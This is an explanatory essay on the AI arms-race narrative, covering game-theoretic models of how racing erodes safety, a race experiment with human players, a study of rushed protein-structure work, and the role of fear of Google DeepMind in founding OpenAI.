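# The AI arms-race narrative: its role in founding AI labs and shaping national policy, and whether it is accurate

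## What the arms-race narrative says and how to test it

The AI arms-race narrative is the belief that rivals are racing to build the most powerful AI, that coming second would be disastrous, and that one's own side must therefore go faster. The rivals may be countries, usually the United States and China, or companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. People have cited this belief as a reason for founding AI companies, releasing products early, restricting computer chip sales and keeping regulation light. Its influence is fairly easy to show, but its accuracy is harder to judge, partly because it combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

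In his Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Marc Thiessen (2026) gave a compact version of the arms-race narrative. He wrote that the real threat is that Americans will panic, "hit the brakes on AI development and lose the AI arms race" to China. The supporting argument comes from Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a defence company that builds autonomous and AI-driven systems and so has a commercial stake in the debate. Brose argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster, whereas better AI helps to build the next generation of AI. On this argument, a country that fell behind might find the gap widening however hard it worked, so America "cannot slow down".

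### Three claims

Thiessen's column contains three claims:

- A rival is racing for the same goal. This is a fact about the rival, and documents, budgets and behaviour bear on it.
- Coming second would be disastrous. This is a claim about the stakes. It concerns a technology that nobody has yet built, so the evidence is mostly argument.
- Going faster is the right response. This is a recommendation, and it needs two further premises: that extra speed would change who wins, and that the speed would not cost more than the win is worth.

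Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose country A is considering rushing to build a powerful AI system. If country B is trying to build the same system but the know-how leaks within months, coming second does little harm and A gains nothing by rushing. Then only the claim about the rival is true. If the first country to have the system would dominate the other, but B is spending its money on factory robots instead, only the claim about the stakes is true, and A can take its time. Finally, B might not be trying and coming second might be harmless, but A should hurry anyway because the system would cure diseases. Then only the recommendation is correct, for a reason unrelated to B.

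Most of the argument in practice comes from a fourth combination, in which B is racing and finishing second would be disastrous, but going faster is still a mistake. B speeds up in response, and the haste makes both systems more dangerous.

### Terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a US–Chinese dialogue on "super intelligence". According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue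 covers topics such as how each side tests advanced models before release, which concerns present-day systems.

A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest current capability. Compute is the computing power used to train and run those models. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months or benchmark points.

Racing dynamics are changes in a developer's behaviour that fear of a rival causes, such as releasing a model earlier or shortening safety tests, whether or not the fear is justified. Safety underinvestment means spending less time, money or compute on safety than the developer would choose if no rival were close. A company that would neglect safety even as a monopolist may be reckless, but racing is not the cause of the neglect.

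### Where the disagreement lies

Sources that seem to disagree about China's aims can all be right. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China racing to develop more powerful models while voicing worries about them, with China closing the gap. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, under pressure from industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. The shrinking gap is evidence of China's ability more than of its aims, and "China" can mean the government or Chinese companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts the Chinese company Alibaba among the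 firms explicitly pursuing superintelligence, but a company's goal does not settle what the government wants.

The claim about the stakes often appears without an argument. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. Bauschard also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count.

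Amadori and colleagues sort the possible answers into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence keeps it under control and gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Under the extinction doctrine, nobody keeps control and everyone dies, including the winner. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of what people now do without overturning the balance of power. Only the dominance doctrine implies that winning the race is safe and losing it is disastrous. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge across all three, so a policymaker who races is betting that the dominance doctrine is right.

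Defenders of the recommendation answer the charge of recklessness by arguing that winning would help to deal with AI's risks. US President Donald Trump told reporters this in September 2026, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller version of the argument in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it, pausing to do extra work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), while a country in a neck-and-neck race cannot. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would do nothing while America pulled ahead, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead for that work. The second objection is more damaging, because although Aschenbrenner is right that a lead gives a country time, somebody has to choose to use that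 time for safety.

### Arms race, commercial race, race to a finish line

"Race" covers at least three kinds of competition, and AI development has some features of each.

In an arms race, states build up weapons largely in response to one another. Two armies that replace old equipment in the same decade are not necessarily racing, since they may only be modernising. Several states are spending more on autonomous weapons, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether they are racing or modernising. An arms race also has no natural end, because each side keeps adjusting its target to the other's stock of weapons.

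The term "arms race" may fit military AI, but it fits AI as a whole badly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the scholarship and finds that researchers tend to reject the term for the whole field because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon. Many prefer "technology race", though they accept that an arms race in military applications could occur within it. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine and predicts many AI arms races rather than a single one between two powers.

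In a commercial race, firms compete for customers, investors and staff. The firm in second place can still have a good business, and one that copies the leader a few months later may do very well. Frontier AI developers compete this way when they sell access to their models and bid against each other for researchers. This competition can produce racing dynamics even without a foreign enemy.

The race to the Moon had a finish line, and the first to reach it won. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* argues that AI has no such line, since no two companies agree on what "smarter than people" means, nobody can say with confidence which of two current models is smarter, and innovations spread so fast that an edge means little. Believers in the dominance doctrine would answer that the finish line is the point where AI can do most of the work of AI research. After that, they expect even a small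 lead to grow until nobody can catch up. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents play a large part in building AI. Whether the process would produce a permanent lead is a separate question, and the case for racing depends most heavily on the answer.

### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one side takes for its own safety look threatening to the other. For example, country A is unsure of country B's intentions, so it trains a larger AI model as a precaution. B doesn't know the model was a precaution, so it trains a larger one too. A then takes B's response as proof that B was racing all along.

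AI is prone to this. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead. A Hoover Institution essay described the US–China security dilemma as severe, apparently worsening, and aggravated by mistrust and misperception.

An example with invented numbers shows when a false belief can start a real race. Each number is how much A values an outcome, and B's table is the same with the roles reversed.

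| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 1 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. If both sides trust each other, they stay at 4, but a rumour that lowers *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough to make A race. B then has reason to race too, and both end at 2, even if the rumour was false at first.

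The result depends on the numbers. If racing alone is worth 5 to A instead of 3, because the winner dominates, then racing is better for A whatever B does. A's opinion of B no longer matters, and both sides still end up with 2 when they could have had 4. If racing alone is worth 3 again but a race by both sides is worth 0, because people lose control of the AI, then holding back is better whatever B does. The narrative's claim about the rival is a claim about *p*, its claim about the stakes sets the numbers in the table, and its recommendation is a choice of row. Talk of a race does the most harm when the stakes are high enough to frighten people but not so high that they would race regardless.

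Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. They also give a precedent for breaking the cycle. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country is safer when its rival can control its own weapons, and it may also be safer when its rival can control its own AI.

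### How the idea developed

The technical idea behind the arms-race narrative came well before the rivalry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would start an "intelligence explosion", with each machine designing a better one. A process that feeds on itself rewards whoever starts it first, and later writers took up that implication. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a formal model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014, and Rendall and colleagues list it among the works that raise the possibility of the winner taking over the world.

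Governments began setting AI goals a few years later, and their aims were broader and vaguer. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Russian President Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By early 2019, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. Politicians who wanted industrial leadership now used the same vocabulary as philosophers who worried about one decisive machine, which made it easy to mistake evidence of one concern for evidence of the other. China's 2030 goal, for instance, is to lead in AI, and reading it as a plan to build superintelligence first requires a further argument.

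In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They wrote that the narrative reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies competed for a limited pool of researchers and states announced their ambitions. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that might encourage collaboration. In a 2026 chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line on the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence, calling it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The two positions are consistent because the earlier paper concerned AI leadership in general, while the later chapter concerns superintelligence.

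### Questions for each case

Four questions help to separate the fear, the response and the facts in any particular case.

- Who feared whom? Letters and plans from the time are better evidence than later recollection, because a founder or official may prefer to remember fear as the motive when money or ambition also played a part. Some people invoke a rival without fearing it. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying around the race comes from the technology industry, which has its own interest in the outcome.
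- What did they do about it? A speech about China is part of the narrative. Racing dynamics require a change in conduct, such as a founding, a launch date or a rule.
- What was the rival doing? The evidence has to come from before the rival could react. Once B has answered A's build-up, B's behaviour no longer shows what B would have done if left alone.
- What would probably have happened without the fear? Companies release products to make money, and states chase prestige; *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites work on the US–Soviet space race that puts prestige near the centre of it. Useful clues are plans that predate the fear, the conduct of similar organisations with no close rival, and whether anyone slowed down on learning that the rival was further behind than they had thought.

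## How racing could cut safety: a model and a measured case

A developer can gain time on a rival by testing less, and the rival can catch up by doing the same. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this worry into a small mathematical model in 2013, and later papers on AI races build on it. The model shows when a race would reduce safety and by how much, but not whether people in real races behave this way. Some of the best measurements of real behavior come from biologists competing to publish the shapes of proteins.

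### The basic model

Armstrong and colleagues model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

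Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. Any lower level of safety is therefore a result of the race.

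### Two teams that know where they stand

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − *D*. Its best way of winning is to go just under that level, which is worth about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

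*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the highest safety level that keeps the follower from cutting corners to overtake is the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*.

If *e* = 0.8 and *D* = 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. At 0.5, the follower would have to set its own safety level just below 0.1 to win, which is worth about 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.2, which is worth more than the 0.12 it would get by losing. So the leader stays at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

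If the leader wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. The extra risk doesn't improve its chance of winning, because with a true lead of 0.4 it would have won at a safety level just under 0.4, even against a follower that took no precautions.

In this example, underestimating the rival is less dangerous than overestimating it, although people who argue for racing usually warn about underestimating. If the true lead is 0.1 and the leader thinks it is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a follower who knows the true position wins with a level just under 0.4. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 60%, compared with 87.5% if the leader had judged its lead correctly.

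The derivation so far covers only the follower's side. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, so the leader must also have no reason to change. This holds if the follower's safety level is exactly *s* − *D* and the leader wins ties, because any extra safety would then make the leader lose the race. An equilibrium therefore exists not only when *s* is *D*/*e* but also at every lower value down to *D*, a range of 0.4 to 0.5 in the example. Armstrong and colleagues give only the top of that range. The lower levels are less plausible because they require the follower to choose a safety level so low that it would rather lose than win with it.

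### More teams and more information

To see how risk varies in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little. They then compare three levels of knowledge. For *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
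|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first and third rows, adding teams raises the risk at every value of *μ*, except where the risk is already negligible. In the middle row, extra teams can make the race safer when *μ* is high, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win against a large field. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three rows. With two teams, halving *e* to 0.5 cuts the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%.

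Surprisingly, the race in the model is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind, and close races are common. A team that does not know any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, so it has less to gain from one.

This result is an average over many possible races. A leader who learns that its lead is larger than *e* will choose complete safety. Publishing a measured lead, such as the US lead over China, would therefore make a race safer if the lead were large and more dangerous if it were small. Unlike the mistaken leader above, who acts confidently on a wrong number, the teams in the first row know that they are uninformed.

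### What later models change

In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change their speed of AI development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that research, a disaster can occur that would permanently end both firms' profits.

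The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to be ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up) is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. In between, both are stable, so the outcome can depend on what the firms expect of each other. Under pacing, a firm in the lead eventually stops and waits for its rival or safety research to catch up. It does so out of self-interest, without any government requiring it. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier, although even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

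Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities, because a firm that breaks the truce can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with Armstrong's conclusion, although it looks like the opposite. A team that chooses only once has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close, whereas firms that can respond to each other can use the same knowledge to check that the other is holding back. AI companies are closer to the second case because they release models repeatedly and can change course, but they also keep their newest models private for a time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) had already studied how uncertainty about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety.

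Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan tuned the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

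Gan adds a comparison of two reasons for racing: each lab bears only part of the risk that its speed creates, and each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but the result depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety also achieves less than the common rule, lowering the risk from 75% to about 54%.

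Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, which agrees with most of Armstrong's results. According to Gan, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn similarly shows that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Some models produce a race almost by assumption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two countries that each value their own capability minus some multiple of the rival's. Each then cuts safety to the minimum, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a leader with a large enough lead has good reason to be careful, because it would lose everything in a disaster.

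Han and colleagues take an evolutionary approach, beginning with *To regulate or not* (2019). Their teams do not calculate the best choice and instead tend to copy strategies that have been doing well. In each round of a race a team plays safe, which costs something, or unsafe, which is faster. The teams then divide the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed. Using the payoff formula in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. A team then earns:

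| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Team plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe play earns more than safe play in the round, whatever the rival does. Any penalty for it has to come from outside the round, such as from an accident, a regulator or lost customers.

### When safety pays

Competition can reward safety. An airline whose planes crashed, for example, would soon lose passengers to its competitors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that customers, liability law and regulation can all make safety profitable for AI companies. They think these incentives sometimes fall short, and much of their paper is about how companies could cooperate when that happens.

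The game above shows how strong these incentives would have to be. *To regulate or not* includes a chance that others discover a team's unsafe work and refuse to use its product, which leaves the whole market to any safe rival. With the same numbers, and ignoring any prize at the end of the race, safety is the better choice against an unsafe rival if the chance of discovery is above about 32%, and against a safe rival too if it is above about 58%.

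The argument therefore works best for harms that customers notice. If a coding assistant deletes a client's files, the client knows whom to blame, can sue and can switch to a competitor. The argument works less well when buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, or when the harm falls on people who never bought the product. It mostly fails for the disaster in Armstrong's model, because the damage would exceed anything the company could pay and the courts might not survive. Regulation can still help in that case by punishing unsafe work before it does harm, but only if inspectors can detect the work and the rules cover the rivals the company fears. A national rule therefore does little to reassure a company worried about a foreign rival.

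Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation where these incentives fall short. They correspond to the parts of the two-country example in the previous section. "High trust" means a high probability *p* that the other side will hold back. "Shared upside" means that both sides gain a lot if both hold back, and "shared downside" means that both lose a lot if both race. "Low exposure" means that a side loses little if it alone holds back, and "low advantage" means that a side gains little if it alone races. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about these conditions, including the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Correcting that belief would lower what Armstrong calls enmity.

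### An experiment with an invented race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play this game online in pairs, each acting as a company. About 340 participants completed it. Each round's payoffs were those in the table above. Safe play moved a player forward one step, and unsafe play one and a half. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback grew with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that the experimenters set.

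Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their play. They found neither effect. In an analysis they had not planned, they found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high.

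This evidence for copying is suggestive but fragile. In another analysis, which allowed each pair to have its own general tendency, the association was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, falling behind was associated with more unsafe play, but this was significant only in some versions of the analysis. Players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent tended to play unsafe more often when they were ahead.

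The rules alone might also explain the copying. With a maximum risk of 60% and a race of average length, players who stick to one choice do better by matching an opponent who does the same. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player can expect 59 by always playing safe and 49 by always playing unsafe. Against an opponent who always plays unsafe, those figures are 5 and 27. Players also have an incentive to play unsafe once, because a single unsafe round carries little risk and is enough to beat an opponent who always plays safe. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much having one reduces safe play.

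*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same game and found that the models followed extreme strategies, while people's behaviour varied more.

### A measured race: protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein used this competition to measure how racing affects quality. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure for precision and fit to the experimental data. The scores measure care in the work rather than the importance of the protein, and researchers cannot manipulate them.

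Hill and Stein studied 20,434 newly solved structures. They first estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure was likely to attract, from facts that researchers would have known before they started. They then compared proteins near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th), leaving out groups with little interest in publishing first. The results were:

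- High-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race in which two teams were working at the same time. The rate for low-potential proteins was about 6%.
- Researchers finished them about two and a half months faster, on a typical time of 1.8 years. The clock starts when a team collects its X-ray data, so it misses the earlier work of growing crystals.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The standard deviation is a measure of how much quality usually varies from one structure to another.

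Controlling for the protein's size and complexity, since important proteins may be harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared projects led by the same scientist, because careless scientists might choose the most glamorous projects. In that comparison, the quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

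The most useful comparison is with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map a wide range of proteins. They care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures in the sample led to a publication, against 83% for other researchers. These groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other researchers rushed them. Quality fell as potential rose in both groups, but it fell much more among the other researchers. Hill and Stein attribute both the extra fall, about 0.4 standard deviations, and a speed-up of just over four months to competition. For low-potential proteins, where there was little reason to race, the two groups produced structures of similar quality.

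The genomics groups also tended to work on smaller and simpler proteins, so the comparison is imperfect. Hill and Stein therefore also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some, chosen at random, that a rival was almost certainly working on it, and told others that a rival was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower for care. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences gave broadly similar results. Both surveys record what people say they would do, but the answers are consistent with the behavior recorded in the archive.

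This can happen even when the prize is not enormous. In a 2023 draft of *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein found that the winners of these races got more attention, but teams beaten to publication were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

Later researchers repaired most of the damage by solving the same protein structures again. An improved structure took 3.1 years on average to appear and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since the archive opened in 1971.

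### From protein structures to AI companies

The effect of believing in a rival is the part of this evidence that applies most easily to AI. The surveyed biologists planned to hurry because they thought they had a rival, and the mistaken leader in Armstrong's model cuts safety for the same reason. An AI company that overestimates its competitors could shorten its tests even if no competitor is close. Hill and Stein's results also suggest that scientists rush the most important projects the most, which is a bad sign for AI because its builders consider it the most important technology in history.

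A drop of 0.4 standard deviations in the quality of a protein structure cannot be converted into a probability of an AI disaster, and there is no agreed score for how safe an AI model is. AI companies also face different incentives from the biologists. Customers use an AI product every day and may abandon it if it is unreliable, so competition could improve the kinds of safety they notice. It gives companies much less reason to take precautions against rare disasters, which customers may never see. AI companies can also watch each other's releases and respond, while the biologists mostly worked in secret until they published.

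The two cases differ most in how easily mistakes can be corrected. Other biologists could solve a poor structure again, at some expense. AI developers can also fix many faults after releasing a model, but they might not get a second chance if a powerful system escaped human control. The same haste is therefore more dangerous in AI, though companies that believe the danger is real also have a stronger reason to hold back.

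AI also lacks a good equivalent of the genomics groups, which did the same kind of work with much less pressure to be first. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a company shortened its safety tests because of a rival or would have done so anyway.

Structural biologists once had a custom that limited the race. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone, so the team could do the slow, careful part of the work without fear of losing. As more researchers entered the field and fewer unsolved proteins remained, the custom became too hard to enforce.

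## The founding of OpenAI and the fear of Google DeepMind

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders did not want Google to be the first to build AGI. Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. The founders' private emails have since become public, so outsiders can compare the founders' fears with what DeepMind was doing.

### DeepMind before OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk that August in which Hassabis told the audience he wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the Millicosm newsletter's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, he thought AGI could solve science and medicine, end poverty and perhaps end war.

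Hassabis thought the best chance of safe AI lay in a "singleton" scenario, in which one project builds the first superintelligence, according to Mallaby's biography as quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, as the Manhattan Project gathered physicists in New Mexico. According to The Wire, he also dreamed of an international body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to oversee the final steps to AGI.

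DeepMind therefore grew out of scientific ambition and the hope of a single careful project, not fear of a rival. But such a project makes the world safer only if it stays ahead of careless ones or persuades them to join. Knowles (2026) notes in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* that Hassabis did want to be first.

DeepMind's work was expensive, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. By late 2012, the investor Peter Thiel, who had backed the company in 2010, would put in no more money. Elon Musk, another investor, thought highly of Hassabis and boasted about his stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped interest Google in buying DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made an unsuccessful bid. According to the LessWrong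 review, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute.

DeepMind's leaders, especially Suleyman, pressed Google to agree to an ethics and safety board. Google set up an ethics board after buying DeepMind, but neither company would say who sat on it, so the board could not reassure outsiders even if it restrained Google.

### Where the emails come from

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted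 its finding and dismissed the claims on 18 May.

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or whether its founders were right about Google. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

OpenAI and Musk each chose which emails to disclose. OpenAI published some on its website in 2024 to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, and others became public through court documents. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines both sets, with many passages blacked out.

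Fear of Google helped Musk argue that OpenAI began as a charitable effort to protect humanity, and it helped OpenAI argue that it had needed investors' money to keep up. The selection of messages may therefore overstate the role of fear and understate that of ambition. However, the founders wrote these messages years before the lawsuit, and several of them led directly to decisions about pay and budgets.

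### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

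This is an early and very clear example of the arms-race narrative inside the industry, but it leaves out two steps. Altman did not consider that a second project might make AI arrive sooner, even if nobody could prevent it, and he gave no reason to expect a new team to be more careful than Google's. A month later he wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement" and proposed a board of five people, including himself and Musk, to decide how to use the technology. He also suggested delaying a public letter about regulating AI, which he and Musk had discussed, until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed to all of it.

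Musk testified that his own motive came from an argument with Page. By his account, he asked what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Musk said he wanted to create the opposite of Google, which to him meant an open-source nonprofit, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

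That account is the recollection of a litigant whose case it helped, but the emails from 2015 support part of it. That November, Musk proposed calling the lab "Freemind" to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists this proposal among the trial exhibits, along with Musk's remark that AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat.

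Mallaby offers a less flattering explanation. He thinks Musk was still bitter about his failed bid for DeepMind and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. When Altman was asked years later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, why he had started OpenAI, he talked about how exciting and beneficial AGI could be, not about Google. These motives can coexist with fear, and the emails do not show whether ambition or distrust of Google would have been enough on its own.

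### Money and staff

Google's size influenced OpenAI's plans before the lab opened. Altman and Brockman planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk objected that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. According to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, together about an eighth of the sum he had proposed.

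On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. He told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be planning to "go to war". The lab's founding staff had accepted salaries of $175,000. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers. Fear of DeepMind changed what OpenAI did, and DeepMind's response appeared to confirm that fear. From DeepMind's side, a new competitor was trying to hire the best people in a small field.

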